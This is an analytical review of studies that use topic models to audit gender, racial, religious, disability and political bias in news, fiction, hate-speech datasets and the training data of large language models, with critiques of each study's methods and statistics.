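Devinney and colleagues consider it an advantage that people have to interpret the topics. They argue that prejudice is complex and depends on context, so researchers cannot fully understand it from numbers alone, and that reading makes them think about how and why a corpus treats groups differently. They admit that a subjective reading may overlook biases that nobody expects and leave questions open.

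In the LGBTQ+ corpus, the top words of the masculine topic were clearly about death and Christianity. They would have been much the same whether the documents described welcoming churches or quoted preachers who condemned homosexuality, so readers could not tell from the words alone which attitude prevailed or whether both were present.

For *Crime and Relationship*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2020) read the 50 documents most strongly associated with each gendered topic. Christianity featured in 17 per cent of the masculine documents from the LGBTQ+ corpus. Some of these offered affirmation, and others quoted pastors who equated queerness with sin. Death featured in 26 per cent, including eight articles about homophobic violence and one about AIDS. Only about 9 per cent of the documents were unrelated to violence or homophobia. "Violence against gay and bisexual men" would therefore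 have been a better label for these documents than "death and Christianity".

None of the top 50 words in the feminine topic for English news refers to violence, but reading the articles behind it showed that 38 per cent discussed abuse, usually within a relationship. The women in them were always the victims. About half of the articles behind the masculine topic also dealt with violence or injury, but the men in them survived stabbings, stood trial or rescued women from fires and abusive partners. A bag-of-words model would have trouble separating these roles even if the lists had included words about violence.

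Some of the patterns came from a few people or from faults in the data. All the articles behind the feminine topic in Swedish news were about celebrities, and 16 per cent of them featured the daughters of one singer, Lill-Babs. Fifteen of the top 50 articles for the masculine topic in the English news were in Italian, a fault nobody had noticed before. Horoscopes clustered in the neutral topic because each one lists all the zodiac signs, whose names are rare elsewhere.

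These percentages describe the documents in which a topic is strongest, so they are not estimates of how the news covers women and men in general. One author read the English documents and another read the Swedish ones, so there is no measure of whether two readers would have classified the same document alike. Reading the documents still settled the question about Christianity, which the top words could not have done.

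### Counting male and female themes in fiction

Religion also leaned male in a 2020 study of fiction by Gala and colleagues. They used TV Tropes, a website whose users describe stock characters and plots and list examples from film, television and literature. The researchers fitted 75 LDA topics to the descriptions and examples of 3,000 strongly gendered tropes, balanced between male and female. They assigned each trope to its most probable topic and compared the numbers of male and female tropes in each topic.

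Of the 75 topics, 45 leaned male and 30 leaned female. The most male topics included spaceships and weapons, physical strength, religion, skill and training, and money. The most female topics included marriage, beauty, nudity, pregnancy and food. Gala and colleagues conclude that male tropes cover a larger and more diverse set of topics than female tropes do.

The split is weak evidence for that conclusion. If each of the 75 topics were equally likely to lean either way, the expected number of male topics would be 37.5, with a standard deviation of √(75 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.3. The observed 45 is about 1.7 standard deviations above that, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in ten. This estimate is rough because topics from the same model are not independent.

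Even a wider margin would be hard to interpret. A topic with 21 male tropes and 20 female ones counts as male, just like a topic with no female tropes. The set was balanced by number of tropes, but if the male entries were longer, the model might have produced more male topics for that reason alone. A better test of diversity would measure how evenly each gender's tropes are spread over the 75 topics.

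The way the tropes were scored also affects what "female" means here. Gala and colleagues express each trope's ratio (its female share relative to the dataset's 32 per cent) in standard deviations from the average trope. The scores run from −1.84 to 4.02, and a trope counts as highly gendered if its score is below −1 or above 1. If the lowest score belongs to tropes with no female words and the highest to tropes with only female words, a score of 1 corresponds to about 48 per cent female words and a score of −1 to about 14 per cent. A trope with slightly more male words than female ones can then count as highly female, whereas a highly male trope needs at least 86 per cent male words. The topic model used the most extreme of the longer tropes, so many of its female tropes probably lie well above the threshold. Still, the scoring makes it unsurprising that one of the most female topics is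 about marriage and has both "wife" and "husband" among its top words.

The religion topic may have a simpler explanation than a link between men and faith. Its first two words are "god" and "jesus", and English writers usually refer to them as "he". A trope about God could score as male even if all the worshippers in the story are women. The gendered word list was also less accurate for women. In a check of 150 examples, 85 per cent of those it classified as male were about a male character, while 72 per cent of those it classified as female were about a female character.

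TV Tropes also reflects the interests of its contributors. Gala and colleagues looked at the profiles of 256 contributors who gave their age and gender, and found that 64 per cent were male and the median age was 20. A skew in the topics may come from the stories themselves, from which stories contributors chose to describe, or from how they described them.

### The size of the difference

In *Faces, Fights, and Families*, Dahllöf and Berglund (2019) measured how far apart the genders are in two collections of Swedish fiction, which a list of male and female topics does not show. One collection contained 121 works, mostly classics, from 1821 to 1941, and the other 231 bestsellers from 2004 to 2017. They counted a paragraph as female if it contained a form of "she" and no form of "he", and as male in the opposite case. They gave the model only nouns and verbs, in overlapping passages of 12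 or 24 words. Because the pronouns were left out, the model could not build a topic around them, whereas a model with gendered seeds does.

For each topic, Dahllöf and Berglund divided its share of the female passages by its share of the male ones. Male passages outnumber female ones by about 3.4 to 1 in the classics, but this does not affect the topic ratios because each share is calculated within its own group. In a model with 20 topics, the most female topics in the classics were dance and music, family relations, and mental states. The most male were church and nation, God and faith, and money and work. In the bestsellers, the most female topics were appearance, family and illness, and eating and drinking, while the most male were war, police work and fighting.

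These themes fit familiar stereotypes, but the differences are modest. Even the most skewed topics, which came from models with 100 topics, had a share about twice as large for one gender as for the other. Such a topic might make up 4 per cent of the female passages and 2 per cent of the male ones. Most topics had no pronounced skew, and Dahllöf and Berglund found the patterns less distinct than they had expected. The six most gendered topics alone give a more polarised picture of Swedish fiction than the full set does.

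The appearance topic in the bestsellers begins with "hair", "dress", "shirt", "shoe" and "skirt". Devinney and colleagues had looked for this association in the news and not found it, so its presence in the bestsellers supports their suggestion that genre makes a difference. Novelists describe people's appearance more often than reporters do. Finding no such link in one kind of text is therefore weak evidence about a training corpus that mixes many kinds.

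The study also found changes over time. Reading and writing was a male theme in the classics but a neutral one in the bestsellers, and eating and drinking changed from a male theme to a female one. Dahllöf and Berglund relate these changes to well-known changes in society, but warn that individual authors may account for some patterns. August Strindberg wrote 23 of the 121 works in the older collection, and one of its topics has his name in its label.

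### Women quoted in Canadian news

*Gender Bias in the News* (Rao and Taboada, 2021) compares the topics of articles that quote more women with those of articles that quote more men. It covers 612,343 articles published by seven Canadian outlets between October 2018 and September 2020. Software identified the people quoted and looked up their gender by name, and 27.9 per cent were women. The researchers fitted 15 topics to each month's articles and labelled them by hand. Lifestyle, entertainment and healthcare were prominent in articles that quoted more women, while sport, politics and business were prominent in those that quoted more men.

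In *Structural Under-Representation of Women in News*, the newest study of these data, Habereder, Kneib and colleagues (2026) found that women account for a minority of quotes even in health reporting. They fitted 15 topics to articles from 2019 to 2024, assigned each article to its most probable topic, and averaged women's share of the quotes by topic, year and the part of the world that the article was about. They then used a second statistical model to group these averages into clusters. In the cluster with the most women, where more than half of the averages were for health and culture, women accounted for 31 per cent of quotes. In the main cluster, which contained 84 per cent of the averages, they accounted for 25 per cent. A third cluster, at 19 per cent, contained only four averages, mainly for sport and road traffic, all from 2020.

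The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Rao and Taboada compared how prominent each topic is in articles that quote mostly women and in articles that quote mostly men, and there are three to four times as many articles in the second group. Suppose 100 articles quote mostly women and 300 quote mostly men, and that 20 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second are about health. Health is then twice as prominent in the articles that quote mostly women, but 30 of the 50 health articles quote mostly men.

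Habereder and colleagues also looked for progress across 165 combinations of topic and region. They found that 86.1 per cent stayed persistently low and 13 (7.9 per cent) improved. Three of those 13 belong to a topic they labelled "Travel", whose most heavily weighted word is "woman", followed by "flight", "travel", "air", "airport", "international", "olympic" and "man". In a trial with 20 topics, the corresponding topic also contained "shelter" and "female". The "Travel" label fits most of the topic's words but doesn't reflect "woman". The share would rise in the same way whether journalists quoted more women about air travel or the topic absorbed more stories about women's sport.

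Rao and Taboada could not have encountered this problem because they had deleted "man", "woman" and "family" from the text, fearing that such common nouns would distort how people labelled the topics. They could still compare the sexes because they took gender from the quotes, but their topic lists could not reveal a theme built around the word "woman".

Neither study explains why journalists quote fewer women. A low share of quotes from women in sports coverage could come from reporters' choice of sources, from editors' choice of which leagues to cover, or from the small number of women who run clubs. Habereder and colleagues say their project does not quantify the reasons. The project also doesn't show how articles present the women they quote.

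### Two magazines over a decade

*Large-scale computational content analysis on magazines targeting men and women* (Kozlowski, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) uses intended readership as its marker of gender. It covers 18,082 articles from *OHLALÁ*, aimed at women, and 6,060 from *Brando*, aimed at men, all dating from 2008 to 2018. Both magazines have the same Argentine publisher, which makes it less likely that differences between companies explain the results, though no public data show who actually reads either magazine.

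They fitted a model with 100 topics and used each topic's top words to choose six relevant to gender stereotypes: family, children, business, fashion, science, and "women as sex objects". They chose these before seeing how the topics were divided between the magazines, so they could not pick the ones with the largest gaps. They then averaged each topic's share over all the articles in each magazine for each year.

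A preprint by Kozlowski, Lozano and colleagues (2020) found that business was more common in the men's magazine and family in the women's, but that both gaps shrank over time. The topic "women as sex objects" was common in the men's magazine, peaked in 2011 and then almost disappeared. According to the abstract, the initial differences in fashion and science persisted, but this does not match the preprint's description of the curves. Fashion was at first more common in the men's magazine, equally common in both in 2010, and then more common in the women's. Science was equally common in both at first, then became more common in the men's magazine around 2010.

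The most striking result is the decline of the "women as sex objects" topic, which coincides with Argentina's first "Slutwalk" protest march in 2011. But five of the topic's top ten words are first names, including "Camilo", which is usually a man's name. The other five are "hot", "versus", "ten", "brunettes" and "mega". These words could come from a recurring feature that compared or ranked women. If so, the topic would have collapsed when the magazine dropped it, whether because of the protests, a new editor or falling interest. Yearly shares can show when content changed, but finding the cause would require other evidence, such as interviews with the editors or a comparison with similar magazines elsewhere.

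Kozlowski and colleagues checked the topics by counting words. For each topic they chose a few unambiguous terms, mostly from its top words, and tracked how often those terms appeared in each magazine. For five of the six topics, the word counts followed the same pattern as the topic. The words chosen for the children topic followed the pattern of the family topic instead, so the researchers set the children topic aside. Its top words had included "kidnap", "sauna" and "goop" as well as "kids" and "school", which suggests that the label described only part of the topic. The check is useful but not fully independent, because a topic's top words tend to rise and fall with it. Agreement between the two measures therefore doesn't prove that a label such as "women as sex objects" is right.

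Word counts also revealed three subjects that an auditor would have missed by looking only at the 100 topics. Horoscope terms were frequent in the women's magazine and became more frequent, but stayed rare in the men's. Words for feminism increased in both magazines from 2015, with a larger rise in the women's. Use of "abortion" rose sharply in the women's magazine in 2018, when Argentina's Congress debated legalisation.

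### From a skewed corpus to a skewed model

In *Masculine Defaults via Gendered Discourse in Podcasts and Large Language Models*, Teleki, Dong and colleagues (2025) analysed the first ten minutes of 15,117 podcast episodes, one from each show. Software transcribed the speech and estimated the speakers' gender from the sound. The researchers fitted 100 LDA topics, labelled them by hand and calculated how their shares varied with gender. Some topics consisted of discourse words, such as "like" and "you know", which help a conversation along but carry little content. The discourse words associated with men tended to occur in episodes about business, technology, politics and video games.

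*OHLALÁ* and *Brando* differ in their subjects, but this result concerns ways of speaking. Most audits delete the words involved as stop words. The result is a correlation across episodes, so it does not show that men's speech habits helped anyone succeed in business, or that a woman who adopted them would benefit.

*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) uses BERTopic to find themes that predict gender. The researchers split each letter into sentences, which gets around BERTopic's limit of one topic per document. The algorithm sorted the sentences into 251 topics, and the researchers recorded which topics were present in each letter. They did not record how often each topic appeared, so the data don't distinguish a letter with one sentence about teaching from a letter with ten.

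Teleki and colleagues then tested a language model from OpenAI. They swapped discourse words associated with one gender for words associated with the other, for example changing "I was going, hey" to "I was like, hey", and compared the embeddings the model produced. The masculine words had more stable representations, which the researchers say may make systems built on the model work better for men. The test doesn't show that podcasts caused the difference, because the researchers did not train the model or vary its training text.

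In *Crime and Relationship*, Devinney and colleagues propose testing whether stereotyped text causes bias in language models by removing strongly stereotyped documents from a corpus, training one model on the original and another on the edited version, and comparing the two on tests of bias. Cleaner text did not consistently improve the scores in Görge and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, which suggests that the answer may vary by corpus and test.

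## Race, religion and migration in datasets of abusive language

Developers train hate speech detectors on posts that people have marked as abusive or harmless. Dataset creators usually search for posts that are likely to be abusive and then have annotators judge them. A topic about Muslims or migrants may therefore reflect the search terms. If the topic is more common in posts marked as abusive, this may also be due to the annotators or the people who wrote the posts.

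Searching saves annotators from reading thousands of harmless posts to find a few abusive ones. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, estimated that between 0.1 and 3 per cent of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. Of the 135 datasets that Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate*, 73 relied on keywords or hashtags. Creators also collected comments from pages that attract abuse (26 datasets) or posts by particular users (25), and some combined methods. Keywords also affect which abuse enters a dataset. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compared three datasets and found that text search raises the share of posts that are offensive but lowers the share of offensive posts that are abusive, because abuse often contains none of the keywords.

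### Search terms that turn into topics

The clearest case is a widely used dataset of about 16,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016. They collected the tweets by searching Twitter for 17 terms, and the results included many tweets about whether women should be football commentators. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) ranked the words in this dataset by how strongly they predicted abuse. "Commentator" came first, "football" third and "announcer" fourth. They then trained a classifier on the dataset and tested it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It classified 70 per cent as abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5 per cent were. A topic model fitted to the same data might well produce a topic that groups words about women and football with insults. An auditor could easily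 mistake this topic for a pattern across Twitter, when it would reflect the 17 searches used to collect the tweets.

A few prolific users can have the same effect. Wiegand and colleagues found that a single account wrote 99 per cent of the tweets marked as racist, and two accounts wrote more than 70 per cent of those marked as sexist. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) applied BERTopic to this dataset and found that a group of words about race and religion appeared only after 2015. This may reflect when one person was posting rather than a change in public debate. Counting the distinct authors behind each topic would help to tell the two apart.

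A classifier, like a search, can select the posts for a topic model. *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2025) used a classifier to sort posts into categories of hate, then fitted LDA within the largest categories. The topics for religious hate overlapped with debates about geopolitics. But LDA was fitted only to posts that the classifier had labelled hateful, so the topics can't show whether harmless posts about religion cover the same subjects.

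### A cursing topic and African-American English

Founta and colleagues wanted a dataset closer to ordinary Twitter. They collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017 and chose 70,000 at random for a dataset of 80,000. The other 10,000, called the "boosted" sample, came from tweets with strongly negative sentiment and at least one word from two lists of offensive terms. When they compared 10,000 tweets from each sample, almost half of the annotators' judgements were "abusive" or "hateful", but the random tweets contributed only about 4 percentage points of that. At these rates, the boosted sample would make up an eighth of the full dataset but supply about three-fifths of its abusive and hateful judgements.

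Davidson and Bhattacharya used a larger version of this dataset, with 99,996 tweets, of which 75,023 remained after cleaning. Annotators had marked 32 per cent of the remaining tweets as abusive or hateful, and the researchers merged these two categories. They could name 23 of the 30 topics, including weather, food, American politics, and religion and spirituality.

For each topic, Davidson and Bhattacharya fitted a linear regression that predicts its share of a tweet from the annotators' verdict and from P(AAE), the estimated probability that the tweet is in African-American English (AAE):

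topic share = a + b × abusive + c × P(AAE) + d × abusive × P(AAE)

"Abusive" is 1 for tweets marked as abusive or hateful and 0 for the rest. The last term lets the two groups have different slopes. As P(AAE) rises from 0 to 1, the expected share of the topic changes by c in normal tweets and by c + d in abusive ones.

Only two topics were strongly associated with abuse. One, "cursing", consists of curse words and a racial term that some Black speakers use among themselves. Its share rises with P(AAE), and rises faster in abusive tweets. When P(AAE) is about 80 per cent, the regression predicts that this topic will fill more than half of a tweet. The other, "cursing and porn", mixes angry outbursts, personal attacks and pornography. It hardly appears in normal tweets, and in abusive ones its share falls as P(AAE) rises. Most of the remaining topics had little connection with dialect or abuse.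 Religion and politics were not strongly associated with abuse in this dataset, whose creators had not searched for those subjects.

Most of the tweets with the largest shares of the cursing topic were not attacks on anyone. In one, the writer complains about Mississippi but wants to be there anyway. Davidson and Bhattacharya say it is "not clear that any of these tweets are intended to be abusive". However, they also found a racist imitation of AAE in the same topic, which a bag-of-words model can't distinguish from real use of the dialect.

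The boosted sample explains part of the link between cursing and abuse, since every tweet in it contains a listed offensive word. If the lists include words that AAE speakers use in a friendly way, the sample will contain too many friendly AAE tweets that look offensive. The annotators may have misjudged these tweets. Forty-eight per cent of Founta and colleagues' annotators were from Venezuela and only 9.8 per cent were from the United States, so many probably had little experience of AAE.

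Experiments give better evidence about annotators than a topic model can. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators were significantly less likely to call an AAE tweet offensive when they knew its dialect. A recent review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), describes a study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Some of the association in the labels therefore comes from the annotators. The cursing topic shows where to look for mislabelled tweets, but people who know the dialect would have to re-annotate a sample of the topic's tweets to estimate how many there are.

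### A dialect score made of words

Davidson and Bhattacharya caution that the dialect predictor may rely on the same cues as the annotators, which would exaggerate the link they found between AAE and abuse. This is a serious problem because of how the predictor works.

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built the predictor from 59 million tweets with known locations. They matched each location to census data for a small area, typically of 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the racial make-up of each user's areas. They then fitted a model with four topics, one each for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian populations. They used Gibbs sampling, much as in LDA, but split α among the topics in proportion to the racial make-up of the user's neighbourhoods. Words common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods gradually become more probable in the corresponding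 topic. A tweet's score is the proportion of its words that the model assigns to that topic (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017, *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*).

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) calls the predictor a topic model. So Davidson and Bhattacharya are in effect relating a tweet's share of one topic to its share of another, and both shares depend on the same words. Suppose a tweet has ten words and the predictor assigns eight to its African-American topic, so that P(AAE) is 80 per cent. If six of those eight are curse words that the structural model assigns to "cursing", that topic's share is 60 per cent. The same six words account for all of the "cursing" share and most of P(AAE).

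The predictor does detect the dialect. Blodgett and colleagues tested 31 spellings that reflect known features of AAE pronunciation, and 30 were at least as probable in the African-American topic as in the others. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in tweets by users the model placed in the African-American group as in tweets by users it placed in the white group. But the topic's most typical words also include altered spellings of curse words, so a tweet can score highly because of its cursing as well as its grammar. Davidson and Bhattacharya could test how much this matters by removing the cursing topic's top words from the predictor's input and rerunning the regression.

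Other evidence suggests that the bias is not just a product of the predictor. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on such datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if the users identified themselves as African American. This comparison does not depend on guessing dialect from words. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets, and all five classified AAE tweets as abusive more often than tweets in standard English. The gap shrank but remained when they compared tweets containing the same keywords. In a reproduction of earlier work, Bose, Pandey and Fund confirmed that swear words affect how hate speech classifiers treat AAE, although the size of the effect depended on how the researchers replaced the words.

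*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) still applies the predictor to Founta and colleagues' tweets, and assigns each tweet to African-American or white-aligned English, whichever is more probable. This discards the uncertainty in the scores, so a tweet with a 51 per cent probability of being in one dialect counts the same as a tweet with a 99 per cent probability.

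### Measuring the influence of keywords: B1 and B2

In *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets*, Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung (2020) tried to measure how closely topics follow the keywords used to build a dataset. They fitted LDA to eleven datasets in English, French, German, Arabic, Italian, Portuguese and Indonesian, without using the annotators' labels. The table gives top words from some of the topics, in English translation.

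| Dataset | How its creators found posts | Some top words of one topic |
|---|---|---|
| German | 10 keywords about the refugee crisis | "asylum seekers", "Merkel" |
| Italian | 5 keywords, with immigrants as a target | "migrants", "Roma", "Italy" |
| Portuguese | 7 keywords | "woman", "refugees", "against" |
| Arabic, on religion | Names of religious groups | "Shia", "Jewish", "Christianity" |
| Arabic, on politics | Accounts of Syrian and Lebanese political figures | "Gebran", "Bassil", "God" |

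Ousidhoum and colleagues observe that the topics in European languages tend to concern immigrants and refugees, while those in Arabic and Indonesian concern other cultural, social and religious issues. The middle column explains much of this contrast. The German dataset has only 469 tweets, all found by searching for words about refugees, so it would have a refugee topic even if most German abuse were about something else. The lists can also be ambiguous. "Roma" is Italian for Rome, but an English reader of the translated list could take it for the ethnic group.

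The two scores start from the similarity between a topic word w and a keyword k. Ousidhoum and colleagues measure it as the cosine similarity of the two words' embeddings, which is 1 for identical words. For a topic t with n top words and a list K of m keywords, they calculate the average and the maximum:

Sim1(t,K) = (1/nm) × Σ sim(w,k), summed over every pair of a topic word and a keyword

Sim2(t,K) = the largest sim(w,k) among those pairs

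B1 is the average of Sim1 over all the topics and measures how similar the topics are to the whole keyword list. B2 is the average of Sim2 over all the topics and measures how close they come to containing a keyword.

Take an invented topic with three top words and a list of two keywords, with these similarities:

| Topic word | "migrant" | "invasion" |
|---|---|---|
| "migrants" | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| "border" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
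| "football" | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Sim1 is the average of the six numbers, 0.43, and Sim2 is 0.9. Replacing "border" and "football" with words that have no similarity to either keyword would lower Sim1 to 0.22 but leave Sim2 at 0.9. One matching word is enough for a high B2, so B2 tends to rise as the lists of top words get longer.

A less obvious weakness of B1 is that a longer keyword list can lower the score. Even a topic made up of exactly the keywords would not score 1, because each keyword is also compared with all the others. If different keywords have an average similarity of 0.3, such a topic would score 0.44 with 5 keywords, as in the Italian list, and 0.31 with 126, as in the Indonesian list. Ousidhoum and colleagues found only a weak correlation between B1 and the number of keywords (about 0.22), but eleven datasets are too few to rule out a substantial effect.

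The score also depends on the number of topics. For the French dataset, B1 was 0.34 with 2 topics, 0.21 with 7 and 0.37 with 100, although the tweets and keywords stayed the same. This was the largest change among the datasets. Still, someone who compared the French dataset with another could find either one more biased, depending on the number of topics they used.

A later survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), suggests looking at the whole curve instead. If B1 stays level as the number of topics grows, the new topics still resemble the keywords, which points to topic bias. But a curve that moves doesn't rule out topic bias. The French curve moves a lot, yet all three words in the French example that Ousidhoum and colleagues print are on the keyword list.

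### Similar scores for different datasets

Ousidhoum and colleagues also sorted keywords by the kind of group the words are used to attack. They calculated B1 for each kind, with 10 topics and with embeddings they trained on hate speech.

| Dataset | Origin | Religion | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Founta and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| English, Waseem and Hovy | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
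| English, Ousidhoum and colleagues' earlier dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Arabic, on religion | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Arabic, on politics | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Arabic, Ousidhoum and colleagues' earlier dataset | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

They point out that the Arabic dataset on religion has similar scores for all three kinds of target, and take this as a sign that it contains targets its creators may have overlooked. But gender has the highest score in all three Arabic datasets, and the gaps between the three scores are almost the same in each. A simpler explanation is that the Arabic gender keywords are closer to abusive language in general. If so, the pattern depends more on the keyword list and the embeddings than on the tweets.

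The first two rows raise a similar doubt. Wiegand and colleagues found severe topic bias in Waseem and Hovy's dataset and much less in Founta and colleagues' mostly random one, yet the two datasets' B1 scores differ by at most 0.02. For two datasets, Ousidhoum and colleagues also replaced the general keyword list with a dataset-specific one, and the scores changed by at most 0.03. They conclude that hate speech datasets are similar despite different collection methods. B1 may instead not be sensitive enough to detect the difference, although it does give their own English dataset a distinctly higher score for gender. Calculating B1 for ordinary tweets collected without a search would provide a baseline.

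Both scores are meant to predict false positives, but Ousidhoum and colleagues did not train classifiers to test whether they do. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) instead applies BERTopic to the posts that a classifier got wrong. The classifier tended to call harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people hateful, and to miss hate in discussions of the American right. It also gave "Muslims are stupid" a 0.68 probability of being hateful, but "They are stupid" only 0.41. Insulting a religious group is closer to hate speech than insulting an unnamed "they", so that gap is not an error in itself. The harmless tweets that the classifier called hateful are better evidence of bias, because someone had judged them harmless.

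### "Mental", "kill" and "gun" in the Jigsaw comments

The online tutorial *Visualizing and Analyzing Jigsaw* shows how an auditor might apply LDA. It fits a ten-topic model to comments about disability from a collection released by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. "Trump" leads one topic's word list, "canada" and "muslim" lead another, and "god" leads a third. The tutorial treats politics as the main theme and also mentions religion, although "mental" leads four of the ten lists. The list led by "god" continues with "one", "women" and "life", so that topic may be about abortion as much as faith.

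The tutorial next finds that "kill" and "gun" are among the words most closely associated with "mental". It also scores single words for toxicity with a classifier, which gives "addict" 0.93 out of 1. It infers from these results that a system trained on the comments could learn to connect mental illness with violence and discriminate against disabled people.

The word lists alone don't support that inference. Words can share a topic without appearing in the same comment, so an auditor first has to count how often "mental" occurs with "gun" or "kill" in one comment, then read a sample of those comments. Some writers may blame shootings on mentally ill people, while others may object to that claim, discuss suicide or describe a mentally ill person killed by police. The auditor also has to read the comments in the "trump" topic, because a writer who calls a politician mentally ill is using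 the illness as an insult. All of these comments need to be compared with similar ones that don't mention mental illness, since guns may be a common subject throughout the collection.

Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues made that last comparison in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020). In the Jigsaw data, 4,889 comments mentioned mental illness and fewer than 100 mentioned each of the other types of disability, which is why the tutorial found so little about physical disability. Annotators had marked 21 per cent of the comments on mental illness as toxic, against 8 per cent of the whole dataset. To keep this gap from distorting the results, the researchers compared equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments with and without a mention of mental illness. "Homeless", "guns" and "drugs" were significantly more common in the comments that mentioned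 mental illness.

To balance the groups, they repeated the 1,030 toxic comments on mental illness until they had 3,859, which makes the scores look more certain than they are. Still, every social term they list would be above the usual threshold for significance even if its score were halved. The association with guns is therefore real in this collection, though the comparison doesn't show what the commenters said about guns.

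Hutchinson and colleagues also tested a toxicity model, which scored "I am a person with mental illness" at 0.62 and "I am a tall person" at 0.03. They suggest that associations in the data may contribute to this difference, but they did not retrain the model on altered comments to test this.

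## Political and religious themes in the training data of large language models

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents, most of them web pages. In post-training, it learns to answer questions and follow instructions from much smaller datasets, which consist largely of example conversations. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues studied data from both stages in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026). They counted left-leaning and right-leaning documents, used a topic model to compare what the two sides write about, and tested whether opinions in the data match those of the models.

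### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Ceron and colleagues drew random samples from the training data of three open models, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two of the six datasets are for post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse.

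| Dataset | Stage and model | Documents | Left | Right | Left for every right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 | Pre-training, OLMo 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino3 | Last part of pre-training, OLMo 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training, Falcon 2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pre-training, Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
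| DPO data | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and by a wider margin in the post-training data. The remaining documents, at least 93 per cent of each sample, counted as neutral because they either aren't political or don't clearly take a side.

Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, sorted the documents by political leaning. If one model labeled a document left or right and the other labeled it neutral, the left or right label was used. If one chose left and the other chose right, Gemma's label was used. The prompt followed American politics, defining Democratic or progressive views as left and Republican or conservative views as right.

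On 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled, this classifier found 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones. It labelled most of the articles it missed as neutral. If it missed web pages at the same rates, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning pages in Dolma3 would be about 2.25 rather than 1.77. It did better on 145 documents from a Dolma training dataset, finding 81 per cent of the left-leaning and 89 per cent of the right-leaning ones.

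That second test contained no neutral documents, so it can't show how often the classifier labels neutral documents as political. Neutral documents are so common in Dolma3 that if the classifier mislabelled just 1 per cent of them, those errors would make up about a sixth of all the documents it labelled political. The errors could push the ratio in either direction.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the result against the sources of the documents. They took 94 popular American news sites and called a site left-leaning if more of its articles leaned left than right. Left-leaning sites supplied 80 to 86 per cent of the documents they could match to these sites in Dolma3, Dolmino3 and RefinedWeb. In Dolma3, the ratio of left to right was 5.5 to 1, about three times the ratio from the classifier. The check supports the direction of the skew but not its size, partly because 74 of the 94 sites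 counted as left-leaning. Ceron and colleagues call the check "classifier-free", but it is not fully independent of the classifier because, according to the paper's appendix, it uses only documents that the classifier had already marked as left or right.

### What each side writes about

For the topic analysis, Ceron and colleagues took up to 3,000 left-leaning and 3,000 right-leaning documents from each dataset. They pooled the documents and divided them into 60 topics with BERTopic, which clusters documents by their embeddings. For each dataset, they then compared the 20 most common topics in left-leaning documents with the 20 most common in right-leaning ones. The table covers eight of the topics and four of the datasets, and shows which of these lists each topic appears in.

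| Leading words of the topic | Dolma3 | Dolmino3 | SFT data | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gay", "lgbtq", "people", "black" | Left | Left | Left | Both |
| "energy", "income", "equity", "housing" | Left | Left | Left | Neither |
| "gender", "women", "stereotypes" | Left | Left | Both | Left |
| "market", "government", "business" | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| "senate", "tax", "state", "pay" | Right | Right | Neither | Both |
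| "police", "gun", "officers" | Both | Right | Right | Right |
| "god", "jesus", "christ", "christian" | Right | Right | Both | Right |
| "god", "people", "life", "like" | Both | Both | Both | Both |

Minority rights, gender equality and affordable housing are mostly themes of left-leaning documents, while markets, taxation, guns and Christianity are mostly themes of right-leaning ones. But in each of these four datasets, the two sides share 14 to 16 of their 20 most common topics, including Donald Trump and elections, China and war, and workers' rights and discrimination law. Guns seem to be a right-wing theme in three of the datasets, but they are common on both sides in Dolma3, the largest.

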